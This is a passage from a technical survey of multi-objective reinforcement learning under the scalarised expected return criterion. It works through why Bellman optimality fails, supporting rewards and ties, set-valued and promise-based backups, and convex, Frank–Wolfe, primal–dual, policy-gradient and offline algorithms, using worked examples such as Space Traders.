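**v**(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ **r**(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) **v**(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This equation contains neither a maximum nor a utility function, so nonlinearity cannot affect it. Each objective has its own set of |S| linear equations, and with γ below 1 they have exactly one solution.

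The earlier leg-by-leg calculation for DI, which gave (0.9, −14.5), applied this equation. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities can estimate these vectors from experience, as in an ordinary problem, and then apply u to the estimate for the start state.

The usual next step, policy improvement, no longer works. With a single objective, changing the action in one state to raise the value there cannot lower the value anywhere else, but under the trader's utility it can. Starting from DI, switching to the direct route at B raises the utility measured at B from −10 to −7.9, because both routes succeed at least 88% of the time. But the resulting policy, DD, succeeds in only 81% of episodes, so its utility at A is minus infinity.

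### The supporting reward and its ties

More of Bellman's equation survives if u is concave and differentiable and the agent may randomise. Let v* be an optimal expected return vector. The earlier test for small mixes shows that v* maximises the weighted sum w·v over all achievable vectors, with weights w = ∇u(v*). This sum is the return in an ordinary problem whose reward is

w·**r**(s, a) = ∇u(v*)·**r**(s, a).

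We can call this the supporting reward, because the line or plane w·v = w·v* supports the achievable set at v*, meaning that it touches the set there and the whole set lies on one side of it. Bellman's optimality equation holds for the supporting reward as it does for any other scalar reward. In every state an optimal policy visits, each action it takes must have the largest action value under this reward. Otherwise the agent could raise w·v above its maximum by replacing that action.

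The branching example has a threshold instead of a smooth utility, but suitable weights exist there too. Suppose success is worth 40 units of cost. On the rare branch, the cheap sub-plan is worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 and the thorough one 40 − 50 = −10, so the agent can choose the cheap one without considering the other branch. On the common branch, trying is worth 0.75 × 40 − 30 = 0, the same as giving up. An agent that may randomise should try with probability 5/6, which lowers the overall success rate to exactly 0.6 and the expected cost to 23.

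With the weights found earlier for Space Traders, 90 for success and 1 for time saved, the routes from B are worth 80 for indirect, 73.1 for direct and 76.5 for teleportation. The agent therefore returns by the indirect route, a choice the thresholded learner got wrong. From A, the values are 68 for indirect, 66.5 for direct and 68 for teleportation. Local comparisons therefore determine the return journey and rule out the direct route from A, but leave a tie there between the indirect route and teleportation.

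This tie matters because the user's goal requires the indirect route in 20% of episodes, while under the supporting reward any proportion is equally good. If the agent breaks the tie by always teleporting, it misses the threshold. If it always takes the indirect route, it needs 22 units of time. Choosing evenly between the routes gives (0.925, −15.25), which meets the threshold but is slower than DI.

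The three-action example has the same feature. The weights at (5, 5) are (1/5, 1/5), so (9, 1) and (1, 9) both score 2. If the weights are slightly wrong, say 0.201 and 0.199, the first action scores 2.008 and the third 1.992, so an ordinary learner would always take the first action and end with a utility of log 9 instead of log 25.

Such ties are unavoidable whenever randomising is strictly better than every deterministic policy. The supporting problem, like any ordinary problem, has an optimal deterministic policy. If it had only one optimal expected return vector, that vector would be v*, so a deterministic policy would attain v* and randomising would not be strictly better.

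To find the proportions, the agent needs the further condition that the weights equal the gradient at its own expected return. The even mix satisfies this condition, but always taking the first action does not. The gradient at (9, 1) is (1/9, 1), and with these weights the third action scores about 9.11 while the first scores 2. In Space Traders, the threshold provides the extra condition.

This approach is also circular, because the agent has to know v* before it can write down the supporting reward. If the user forbids randomisation, suitable weights may not exist. They do exist in the branching example, where any value of success between 40 and 80 makes the plan that costs 27 optimal. But no weights make DI optimal, because it lies strictly inside the achievable set.

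### Whether a single reward can express the goal

These ties are relevant to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The optimal policy maximises the supporting reward, which might seem to confirm the hypothesis.

Szepesvári argues that the inference is flawed. Some deterministic policy always maximises the combined reward, but in some constrained problems every deterministic policy is suboptimal, so maximising the combined reward is not enough. In the simplest example from his essay, the agent repeatedly chooses between an action with cost 1 and an action with cost 0, and must take the costly action at least half the time. The best policy takes it exactly half the time. The weight that combines cost and constraint into one reward is 1, so both actions are worth 0 and every policy maximises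 the combined reward, including the one that violates the constraint by never taking the costly action.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she does. But if she always played rock, Bob could switch to paper and beat her, so she should also play each move a third of the time.

The comparison is more than an analogy, because any differentiable concave utility can be rewritten as a game. In the three-action example,

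log v₁ + log v₂ = min over w of [ w·v − log w₁ − log w₂ − 2 ],

where w₁ and w₂ are positive. The agent chooses a policy to make the bracket large, and an opponent chooses the weights to make it small. Against the even mix, the opponent's best weights are (1/5, 1/5), and the bracket equals log 25. Always taking the first action would also give log 25 against those weights, but the opponent would then switch to (1/9, 1) and reduce the bracket to log 9. For each fixed w, the agent faces an ordinary problem. The goal as a whole corresponds to a reward whose weights change with the policy.

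No fixed reward can reproduce the user's preferences under SER, even if it depends on the entire history of an episode. Under any such reward, a mixture's expected total is the weighted average of the totals of its base policies. An even mix of the first and third actions can therefore never score higher than both, but the SER user strictly prefers it to both. The independence axiom of expected utility theory rules out this preference for the same reason. An ESR user has no such preference, so a single reward that depends on the accrued totals is enough.

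In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. An SER goal that makes a mixture strictly better than each of its parts cannot meet them. The supporting reward still leads to the right behaviour in a particular problem if a deterministic policy attains v* and no other vector ties with v*.

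### Backing up sets of vectors

One way to repair dynamic programming is to stop looking for a single best value at each state. The agent instead stores a set V(s) of return vectors that it could obtain from s onwards. To update the set, it takes each action a, picks one vector **v**(s′) from the set of every possible next state, and computes

**r**(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) **v**(s′).

It does this for all combinations and discards the dominated results. Only at the start state does it apply u.

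With any increasing utility, an agent never loses by restricting itself to undominated continuations, so a weaker form of Bellman's second property survives. Each new vector is a weighted sum of later ones with nonnegative weights, so replacing a dominated continuation with one that dominates it makes no objective worse.

Bryce and colleagues apply this method to their example, where each vector gives the expected cost and the probability of failure. The set is {(50, 0), (10, 0.5)} on the rare branch and {(30, 0.25), (0, 1)} on the common one. Combining one vector from each branch gives {(35, 0.2), (27, 0.3), (11, 0.8), (3, 0.9)} at the start. None of these dominates another, so the agent keeps all four and can choose (27, 0.3).

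In Space Traders, the set at B contains the vectors of all three return routes. Combining them with the three routes out gives the nine deterministic policies, of which II, DI, TI, DT and TT are undominated. Of these, DI is best under the trader's utility. The method also generates ID, the plan the thresholded learner settled on, but discards it because DI dominates it.

If the agent may randomise, it needs to keep only the vectors that are best for some weighted sum. At B, the trader can then drop the direct route, because mixtures of the other two are better. Of the six combinations that remain at A, only TT, TI and II are best for some weighted sum, and the trader can build its best mixture from these three policies.

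The main difficulty is the number of combinations. If an action has six possible next states with ten vectors each, one update produces a million candidates. Bryce and colleagues note that the set of undominated vectors can grow exponentially. They shrink it by also discarding any vector that another dominates to within a factor of 1 + ε on every objective. This set is much smaller, but computing it may still take exponential time.

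With an infinite horizon, the exact set of undominated returns may be infinite. White's problem with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) has a single state, but at γ = 0.9 its deterministic policies attain every point on a line segment, and none of these points dominates another. If the agent may randomise, it can attain every point on the segment by mixing the policies at the two ends.

White also proposed set-valued value iteration in 1982. Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2023) write in *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* that this method and its variants have to go through every state, which limits them to fairly small problems. Vamplew and colleagues point out that learning is also difficult because the number of vectors differs from state to state, while conventional function approximators, such as neural networks, produce outputs of a fixed size.

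### Carrying a promised return vector

An agent needs more than a set of attainable vectors to know how to act. Suppose it has chosen (27, 0.3) in the branching example and reaches the rare branch. Both sub-plans there are undominated, but only the cheap one belongs to the chosen plan. Vamplew and colleagues warn that when transitions are random, existing set-valued learning methods do not necessarily keep track of which sub-plan the chosen plan requires.

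Bryce and colleagues make the action depend on both the state and the chosen vector. We can think of this vector as a promise about the expected return from the current state onwards. If the agent holds the promise **v** in state s, it picks an action a and a new promise **v**(s′) for each possible next state, so that

**r**(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) **v**(s′) = **v**.

Every new promise must be achievable from its state. In the branching example, the agent starts with the promise (27, 0.3), which becomes (10, 0.5) on the rare branch or (30, 0.25) on the common one. The new promise identifies which sub-plan to follow on that branch. In Space Traders, an agent that follows DI starts with (0.9, −14.5) and arrives at B with (1, −10), which only the indirect route can achieve.

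Unlike the accrued reward, the promise reflects the agent's plans for the other branches. When the agent sets new promises, it takes into account the probability of every branch and the return planned for each. It can then act on the promise for its current branch without considering the others again. With the promise included in the state, the best continuation again depends only on the current state.

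White's problem shows how promises change over time. At γ = 0.9, suppose the agent has promised (15, 15) and takes the first action, which earns (3, 0). The new promise is what remains, divided by γ to allow for the passing of one step:

((15 − 3)/0.9, 15/0.9) ≈ (13.33, 16.67).

After taking the first action again, the agent holds a promise of about (11.48, 18.52). The first entry falls to about 1.77 after six steps, less than the 3 that the first action earns. Taking that action again would leave a negative promise on the first objective, which no policy could fulfil, so the agent switches to the second action. This produces the same deterministic sequence as the balance in the previous section. McMahan's demand is likewise a promise about a single objective, the expected reward.

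An agent that is allowed to randomise does not need the promise while acting, because some stationary policy attains the same expected return vector. A deterministic agent uses the promise as a form of memory, and may need to take different actions on two visits to the same state because the promises differ.

The agent uses u only once per episode, to choose the first promise. Under DI, a ship that arrives at B has promised a guaranteed return in 10 units of time. If it applied the trader's utility afresh at B, it would choose the direct route, which also succeeds at least 88% of the time and saves 2.1 units on average. That would break its promise, and if every ship did this, the trader would succeed in only 81% of episodes.

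## Algorithms for finding the optimal policy

If u is concave and the agent may randomise, finding the best policy under SER is a convex optimisation problem. Several families of algorithms rely on this. Some return one stochastic policy, while others return a list of policies to mix. An agent that uses only the last policy on the list can do badly.

### Convex programming with a known model

The most direct method needs the transition probabilities, the mean rewards, the starting distribution and u. Its unknowns are the entries d(s, a) of the occupancy measure. It solves

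maximise u(Σ d(s, a) **r**(s, a)),

subject to the flow equations and d(s, a) ≥ 0. The expected return vector is linear in d, so standard software finds the global optimum for a concave u. Dividing each d(s, a) by d(s) then gives a stationary stochastic policy. For episodes of fixed length, Kim and colleagues use a separate set of unknowns for each time step.

In Space Traders there are six unknowns, one for each route on each leg. The three for planet A sum to 1, and the three for planet B sum to the expected number of arrivals,

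d(B) = d(A, Indirect) + 0.9 d(A, Direct) + 0.85 d(A, Teleport).

The program minimises the mean travel time,

12 d(A, Indirect) + 5.5 d(A, Direct) + 10 d(B, Indirect) + 7.9 d(B, Direct),

while keeping the probability of success high enough:

d(B, Indirect) + 0.9 d(B, Direct) + 0.85 d(B, Teleport) ≥ 0.88.

The solution is d(A, Indirect) = 0.2, d(A, Teleport) = 0.8 and d(B, Indirect) = 0.88, which is the best mixture found earlier. The program gives the proportions directly, whereas the supporting reward leaves a tie at A.

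A linear program can also maximise the generalised Gini function. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the function equals the smaller of 0.7v₁ + 0.3v₂ and 0.3v₁ + 0.7v₂. One can therefore add a variable z, require it to be no larger than either sum, and maximise z.

This method requires a model and becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. If u is not concave, the solver may stop at a local optimum. Kim and colleagues point out that if the criterion also applies a nonlinear function to each episode, the state must include the accrued reward. Because that reward can take a continuum of values, the program can be infinite even for a small environment.

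If the model is known but the utility is not, an algorithm can compute the whole Pareto front first. The algorithm of Li and colleagues solves one ordinary problem to find a first corner. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from the current one in a single state, works out which faces of the front meet at that corner, and moves on to the neighbouring corners. On Space Traders, a search like this from TI needs to evaluate only II, DI, TD and TT to find both useful edges, from TI to II and from TI to TT. The algorithm takes one round per corner of the front, and the number of corners can be very large.

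### Frank–Wolfe methods

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method in 1956 that replaces one nonlinear problem with a sequence of linear ones. Under SER, each linear problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The method therefore needs only an ordinary solver, a way to estimate a policy's expected return vector, and the gradient of u. It starts from any policy and repeats three steps:

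1. Compute ∇u(v) at the current expected return vector v.
2. Find a policy that maximises the ordinary reward ∇u(v)·**r**, and call its expected return vector w.
3. Give the new policy a share η of the mixture, so that v becomes (1 − η)v + ηw.

In the three-action example, suppose the agent starts with the first action, whose expected return is (9, 1). The gradient there is (1/9, 1). With these weights, the first action scores 2 and the third about 9.11, so the solver selects the third. A half step toward it gives ½(9, 1) + ½(1, 9) = (5, 5), the optimum.

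For a concave u, ∇u(v)·(w − v) is an upper bound on how much utility the agent can still gain, so it can be used to decide when to stop. At (9, 1) the bound is 7.11, although the true gain is only log 25 − log 9, or about 1.02. At (5, 5) the bound is zero, so the method stops.

The half step was a lucky choice. A common rule uses η = 2/(k + 2) at step k, starting from k = 0. The first step moves entirely to (1, 9), and the next four give (6.33, 3.67), (3.67, 6.33), (5.8, 4.2) and (4.2, 5.8). The mixture approaches (5, 5), alternating between sides, but each policy the solver returns still takes one of the two extreme actions.

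The output is a mixture of policies, with at most one new policy added per step. One can reduce the number of policies with the Carathéodory argument given earlier, or convert the mixture into a single stationary policy. The main drawback is that every step requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

The method also needs a finite gradient. The trader's threshold utility has no gradient at 0.88, and log utility has an infinite one if any objective's expected return is zero. With log utility in the earlier example, where the returns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the agent therefore has to start from a policy that uses all three actions. With a convex u, the method can stop immediately at a poor corner, as it would at (9, 1) under v₁² + 2v₂².

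### Primal–dual methods

Primal–dual methods treat SER as the game described in the previous section, in which an agent chooses a policy and an opponent chooses weights. A learner can play both sides, alternately improving the policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights to the policy's returns. These methods change the weights before fully solving the problem for the current ones.

Suppose the agent always plays its best action against the current weights, and the opponent changes each weight from wᵢ to wᵢ − 0.01(vᵢ − 1/wᵢ). A weight falls when its objective's return vᵢ is above 1/wᵢ and rises when it is below. The first six rounds from starting weights of (0.3, 0.2) are as follows.

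| Round | Weights | Best action | Average return so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.300, 0.200) | First | (9, 1) |
| 2 | (0.243, 0.240) | First | (9, 1) |
| 3 | (0.194, 0.272) | Third | (6.33, 3.67) |
| 4 | (0.236, 0.218) | First | (7, 3) |
| 5 | (0.188, 0.254) | Third | (5.8, 4.2) |
| 6 | (0.231, 0.204) | First | (6.33, 3.67) |

From round 2 onwards, the agent alternates between the two actions. After 100 rounds the average return is (5.08, 4.92), close to the optimum, but the current policy at any round has a utility of only log 9. A smaller step size brings the weights closer to (0.2, 0.2) but does not improve the policy, because the best action still changes whenever one weight overtakes the other.

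*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for constraints on long-run average rewards. In its example, an agent moves among three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. From R₀ it has to move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. If it chooses between its two options with equal probability in every region, it spends a third of its time in each, which is optimal.

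With a weight of 1 on each constraint, all three regions are worth the same, so every policy maximises the combined reward, including one that stays in R₁ forever. No other weights make the optimal policy the only maximiser either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that methods that adjust the weights do not in general converge to an optimal policy.

They prove that the agent's behaviour while the weights are being adjusted is nevertheless good. The agent follows the best policy for its current weights for a fixed number of steps, then raises the weight on each constraint it fell short of and lowers the weight on each one it exceeded. If some policy satisfies all constraints with room to spare, the rewards are bounded, and each period gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's average reward, then a single unending run satisfies the constraints with probability 1. Its expected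 average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size for the weights and B is the largest possible gap between a reward and its requirement. In the three-region example B is ⅔, so with a step size of 0.1 the expected average reward is at most about 0.022 below the best possible.

The constraints hold because each shortfall raises a weight. A persistent shortfall would make that weight grow without limit, so if the weight stays bounded, the average shortfall must shrink to zero.

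Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make the weights part of the state and train the policy on weights sampled from a range of values. After deployment, the agent continues to update the weights and acts on their current values. The weights record which requirements are behind schedule, much like the balance that selects actions in White's problem. In an episodic problem, the agent could update them between episodes and alternate between (9, 1) and (1, 9) without tossing a coin. The drawback is that the agent must continue to observe its rewards after deployment, as Vamplew and Foale stress for augmented states.

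Another remedy is to change the updates so that the last policy converges too. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example that can test this, in which the agent must take an action with reward −1 at least half the time. If the agent takes this action with probability p and the constraint has weight λ, the payoff of the game is −p + λ(p − ½), and the solution is p = ½, λ = 1. If both players take gradient steps of size η, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round as long as p stays between 0 and 1, so the players spiral outwards.

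*ReLOAD* (2023) uses "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from the last change in the gradient. In round k, the player moves along 2gₖ − gₖ₋₁ instead of the gradient gₖ. In the test case, the squared distance is then eventually multiplied by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 each round. With η = 0.3, it falls by 10% per round, whereas ordinary updates increase it by 9%. *ReLOAD* proves that the occupancy measure and the weights converge together for step sizes between 0 and ½. The proof covers updates made directly to the occupancy measure, and a neural network can only approximate these updates. *ReLOAD* also reports that maximising the reward with the final weights does not match its performance, as expected when several policies tie.

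*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with constraints that apply separately in each state, and dampens the oscillations with a quadratic penalty for violating them. Under SER the same idea would penalise the square of an average shortfall, which can break ties between policies. But this penalty is a nonlinear function of an average, so the agent could no longer improve its policy with an ordinary solver.

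Qiu and colleagues use alternating updates to minimise the Tchebycheff function. This function is the largest weighted shortfall across the objectives, so minimising it is again equivalent to a game against an opponent who puts weights on the objectives. The model is unknown, so their algorithm adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It comes within ε of the optimum after a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. A second version explores before the user states any preferences and can then compute policies for any number of preferences from the same data. The guarantees cover stochastic policies in problems with finitely many states and actions.

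### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a stochastic policy, usually a neural network, in the direction that raises utility. It requires episodes but no model. By the chain rule, the gradient of u(v(π)) with respect to θ is the sum over objectives of

(rate at which u rises with vᵢ) × (gradient of vᵢ with respect to θ).

The standard formula for a single objective gives the second factor. Combining the objectives, the gradient is

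E[ (w·G) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], where w = ∇u(v(π)).

Here G is an episode's return vector and the last ∇ is with respect to θ. The agent therefore takes an ordinary gradient step for the reward w·**r**, then recomputes w as its returns change.

Suppose the agent takes the three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its expected return vector is (7.7, 2.1), so the weights are about (0.13, 0.48). The actions' scores are 1.65, 2.42 and 4.42, and their average under the policy is 2, so the step shifts probability from the first action to the other two, mostly the third. Near (5, 5) the steps become smaller, and the policy can settle on an even mix. The method doesn't need to store earlier policies.

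For a concave u, this method has no bad local optima if the agent can set every action probability separately and visits every state. From any suboptimal policy, the agent can shift its occupancy measure slightly towards that of the best policy, which raises utility and changes the action probabilities only slightly. A network that shares parameters between states may be unable to make that change.

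Progress can also be very slow. In the usual softmax parameterisation, each action has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient for the score is proportional to the action's current probability. If the agent takes the third action only once in 1,000 episodes, the gradient for its score is about 0.007, compared with 0.24 in the example above.

The agent also has to estimate v(π). If u is concave, applying it to a sampled average underestimates u(v(π)) on average, by Jensen's inequality. With three episodes of the even mix, for example, the estimate averages about 2.91 instead of 3.22.

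The estimated gradient can be even further from the true gradient if the agent uses a single episode both to estimate the weights and to measure the return. With log utility, w·G is then G₁/G₁ + G₂/G₂ = 2 whatever happens in the episode, so the expected gradient is zero for every policy and the agent learns nothing.

Estimating the weights from separate episodes avoids this problem but leaves a smaller bias, because the average of 1/x is larger than 1 divided by the average of x. With the utility log v₁ + 4 log v₂, the agent should take the first action 12.5% of the time and the third action otherwise. If it estimates the weights from two separate episodes at each step, it ends up taking the first action about 20% of the time. The bias shrinks as the number of episodes grows, so a running average over many recent episodes works better, provided the policy changes slowly enough that old returns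 still reflect the current policy.

### Merging policies into one network

Frank–Wolfe and primal–dual methods may produce many networks. Averaging the networks' parameters does not average their occupancy measures, or even their action probabilities.

Two softmax policy networks might give the three actions scores of (20, 15, 0) and (0, 15, 20). The first network then takes the first action 99.3% of the time, and the second takes the third action equally often. Averaging their scores gives (10, 15, 10), so the merged policy takes the second action 98.7% of the time. Its expected return is about (4.01, 4.01), while an even mixture of the two networks gets almost (5, 5). Averaging would have worked if the second action had a score of 0 in both networks, so the result depends on how each network scores an action that neither normally takes.

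Averaging the action probabilities would fix this one-step example, but not problems with several steps, as we saw with the fair coin at both planets. Instead, the agent can keep all the networks and draw one at the start of each episode. Alternatively, it can train a new network to imitate the actions in a large sample of the mixture's episodes, which gives the mixture's stationary equivalent.

Rewarded soups trains one large neural network per reward and interpolates between the networks' parameters. Li and colleagues point out that the proof of its optimality assumes each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, which does not hold in general Markov decision processes. The interpolated network may still perform well, particularly if the trained networks started from the same parameters and changed little, but its expected return vector has to be measured.

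### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. This changes whether the optimal policy has to be a mixture. Suppose the model produces an answer y to a prompt x, and training maximises

u(v(π)) − β KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the original model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a concave u, the optimal policy is

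π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(w·**r**(x, y)/β),

with weights w that match the optimal expected return vector. The same form holds when training maximises the smallest expected reward, or one expected reward subject to constraints on others, if some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare.

The penalty is strictly convex, so for fixed weights there is exactly one best policy. This policy is stochastic, and a single language model can represent it because it already samples its answers at random. There is therefore no need to choose at random between several models. When β is small, however, some of the model's answers to the same prompt may still favour one objective and others another.

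The three-action example shows how the penalty breaks ties. If π₀ chooses evenly among the actions and β = 0.1, the best policy takes the first and third actions 49.5% of the time each and the second 0.9% of the time, for an expected return of about (4.99, 4.99). If the weights are slightly wrong, at (0.201, 0.199), the first and third probabilities change only to 53.5% and 45.6%. Without the penalty, an ordinary learner with the same error would always take the first action.

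### Learning from a fixed dataset

AETDICE, by Kim and colleagues, uses a similar penalty for offline problems, in which the agent learns from recorded data and cannot try new actions in the environment. It extends FairDICE, a method for SER that several of the same researchers published in 2025, to criteria that also apply a nonlinear function to each episode.

Its input is a set of recorded transitions with their reward vectors and time steps. It maximises

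G(**k**) − β × (distance between the new occupancy measure and the data),

subject to the flow equations and the condition that **k** equals the new policy's expected return vector. G is the utility under SER. Treating **k** as a separate unknown means that the method never applies G to a sampled average, which avoids the bias described for policy gradients.

The algorithm then works as follows:

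1. It gives each objective a weight μᵢ and each state a value ν(s), and adjusts both to minimise a loss computed from the data. At the optimum, μ is the gradient of G at the expected return vector.
2. For each recorded transition from s to s′, it computes an advantage, e = μ·**r** + ν(s′) − ν(s).
3. It gives the recorded action an importance of 1 + e/β, or zero if this is negative.
4. It trains a policy to imitate the data, counting each action in proportion to its importance.

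In the three-action example, suppose the data contain each action equally often. If β is at most 4/15 (about 0.27), the second action gets an importance of zero and the others get 1.5 each, so the learned policy takes the first and third actions half the time each. With β = 1, the policy still takes the second action about 24% of the time, and its expected return is about (4.76, 4.76).

Kim and colleagues had to tune β between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶. They explain that the data came from policies reflecting different preferences, so the best policy for a new utility may have to differ greatly from the average behaviour. The theory requires the data to contain every action in every reachable state and, for criteria that depend on the accrued reward, at every reachable total of that reward.

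One bias remains when transitions are random. The advantage should use the average value over possible next states, but the algorithm puts the value of the next state that occurred inside a convex function, so Jensen's inequality applies again. The experiments barely test for this bias, because actions have essentially deterministic effects in the grid, maze and simulated robot tasks.

The data for the taxi experiment described earlier came from policies that each served one objective and were switched at fixed times within an episode. Kim and colleagues trained a policy for each criterion and scored each policy under every criterion, with three random seeds. The scores below are on a logarithmic scale, and the middle criterion sets α to 0.5.

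| Trained for | ESR score | Middle score | SER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | **1.197** | −0.797 | 1.130 |
| Middle criterion | 0.193 | **−0.788** | 1.748 |
| SER | 0.110 | −1.045 | **1.804** |

Each policy did best on its own criterion, so the choice of criterion mattered in practice. The middle policy lost only 0.056 of the SER score but most of the ESR score.

In a maze with two goals, the SER policy scored 9.74 under SER, compared with 3.81 for a policy trained on an equally weighted sum. The weighted-sum policy earned a larger total reward, 417 against 284, which fits the tendency of weighted sums to favour one objective. With three goals, the gap in SER scores was much smaller, 12.81 against 12.27. The maze experiments did not include FairDICE, so they support the general approach more than the extension.

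A simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for moving in two perpendicular directions, with a convex function applied to each episode's returns and a logarithm to their averages. It learned a mixture, moving in one direction in 67% of episodes and in the other in 33%. On the expert dataset, AETDICE scored 13.69, while the best weighted sum scored 13.05 and FairDICE scored 13.04. On a simulated walking robot, AETDICE scored 13.87, with a standard deviation of 0.78 over five seeds, barely above FairDICE's 13.78.

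### Q-learning with a welfare function in each state

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* takes a more local approach. It proposes three versions of deep Q-learning for the generalised Gini function. One network estimates return vectors for many different welfare weights, which the learner samples during training:

- F-MDQ chooses the next action whose estimated return vector, together with the immediate reward, has the highest welfare score.
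- FN-MDQ adds the accrued reward to the state.
- FNS-MDQ also lets the agent randomise, and replaces the best welfare score with a sum over actions.

The stated goal is to maximise the welfare of the expected return vector (SER), but the updates do not reliably do this when the environment is random. Suppose each episode leads with equal probability to a left state, where the agent chooses between (9, 1) and (4, 4), or a right state, where it chooses between (1, 9) and (4, 4). With weights of 0.7 on the smaller component and 0.3 on the larger, the extreme returns score 3.4 and (4, 4) scores 4, so the agent chooses (4, 4) in both states. Choosing the extreme return in each state would give an expected return of (5, 5), which scores 5. Adding the accrued reward does not change the agent's choices, since it is zero in both states.

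The same rule gives the right answer when the chance event comes after the choice. Suppose one action leads to (9, 1) or (1, 9) with equal probability, and the other always gives (4, 4). The estimated return vector of the risky action is (5, 5), so the agent chooses it, which is optimal under SER. The updates average over events that can still happen, but not over outcomes in branches the current episode did not take.

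The stochastic version does not solve this problem. Its formula applies the welfare function to π(a)Q(a) for each action separately and adds the results. For the Gini function, this equals the average of the actions' welfare scores, so the formula gives the agent no reason to mix actions. An even mix of (9, 1) and (1, 9) scores 3.4, the same as either action alone, although its expected return of (5, 5) has a welfare of 5.

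The paper also claims that some policy in the convex coverage set always maximises the Gini function. This is true if the set includes mixtures, but not if it contains only deterministic policies. In the three-action example, such a set contains (9, 1) and (1, 9), which both score less than (4, 4). The proof establishes that there is a best policy for each ordering of the weights, but these policies may differ, and the Gini function requires one policy to do well under all orderings.

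The experiments covered conserving sea otters and northern abalone, gathering three resources on a 5 × 5 grid, and advertising seven products on the web. The paper reports averages over five seeds. Its methods had the highest welfare scores in all three problems, but this is a weak test because the baselines did not optimise that score. The paper also reports hypervolume, the size of the region of return vectors that a method's solutions dominate.

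| Method | Conservation (10⁴) | Resources (10⁵) | Advertising (10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

FNS-MDQ had a clear advantage only in resource gathering. Since its formula does not reward mixing, the gain may come from better exploration during training, which the paper also suggests as a benefit. Comparing these methods with the convex program on a small random problem would show how close they come to the SER optimum.

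### Repairing value-based learning on Space Traders

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* tested whether Q-learning could find DI, the best deterministic policy in Space Traders. The baseline added the accrued expected reward to the state and chose actions by thresholded lexicographic ordering. A second approach changed the reward signal, and a third used statistics from all episodes when choosing actions. The fourth used options, which fix the agent's actions for several steps. Each approach had 20 trials of 20,000 episodes, and a trial succeeded if the final greedy policy was DI.

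The study concludes that all these approaches have limitations and that noisy value estimates strongly affect whether the learner converges. It also tests whether methods that solved the original problem still work when the environment is changed slightly.

Its learning rate of 0.01 leaves enough noise in the estimates to make a safe route look unsafe. With a constant rate α, the long-run standard deviation of an estimate is √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single outcome. The direct route from B succeeds with probability 0.9, so a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.021. The threshold of 0.88 is only 0.02 below the true value, so the estimate falls below it about 17% of the time.

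With a threshold, an error this small can change the expected travel time by many units, whereas in an ordinary problem it could only make the agent choose an action that is almost as good. The study therefore also ran versions in which the learning rate fell to zero, so that the estimates could settle. This cannot make the baseline find the optimal policy, because even exact values lead it to ID.

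Options remove that problem if each one covers a complete journey. The agent then compares the nine plans at A, where the threshold of 0.88 applies, and with exact values it chooses DI. Noise still matters, because the estimated success rate of DI varies as much as that of the direct route from B. TI is faster but succeeds only 85% of the time, and it would appear to meet the threshold about 12% of the time, so the learning rate has to fall here too. The number of complete plans also grows quickly, and a journey with twelve legs and three routes on each would have 531,441 of them, even if the agent never changed plans in response to events on the way.

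## What happens when the agent replans mid-episode

The algorithms in the previous section choose a policy before the episode starts. Many agents also replan during the episode, for example because they can only look a few steps ahead. With a single objective this does no harm, because the rest of an optimal policy is still optimal from every state it reaches, so replanning produces the same actions or equally good ones. Under SER, replanning can produce a different plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. This is called dynamic inconsistency, or time inconsistency in much of the literature.

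### Three objectives for the rest of the episode

Suppose the agent has reached a point h in the episode, where h includes everything it has seen and done so far, coin tosses among them. After t steps it has an accrued return vector g. Let v(σ) be the expected return of a continuation σ, counted as if the episode began at h. The agent might maximise any of the following:

1. the utility of the expected return from here on, u(v(σ));
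2. the utility of the return so far plus the expected remainder, u(g + γᵗv(σ));
3. the utility of the whole episode's expected return, u(P(h)(g + γᵗv(σ)) + (1 − P(h))m).

In the third expression, P(h) is the probability that the original plan leads to h, and m is the average return of the episodes that do not reach h.

Only the third objective guarantees that the original plan remains optimal. If the agent replaces the rest of its plan at h with σ and changes nothing else, the result is another complete policy, and the third expression is that policy's SER score. The original plan already had the highest SER score available, so no replacement can beat it, whatever u is.

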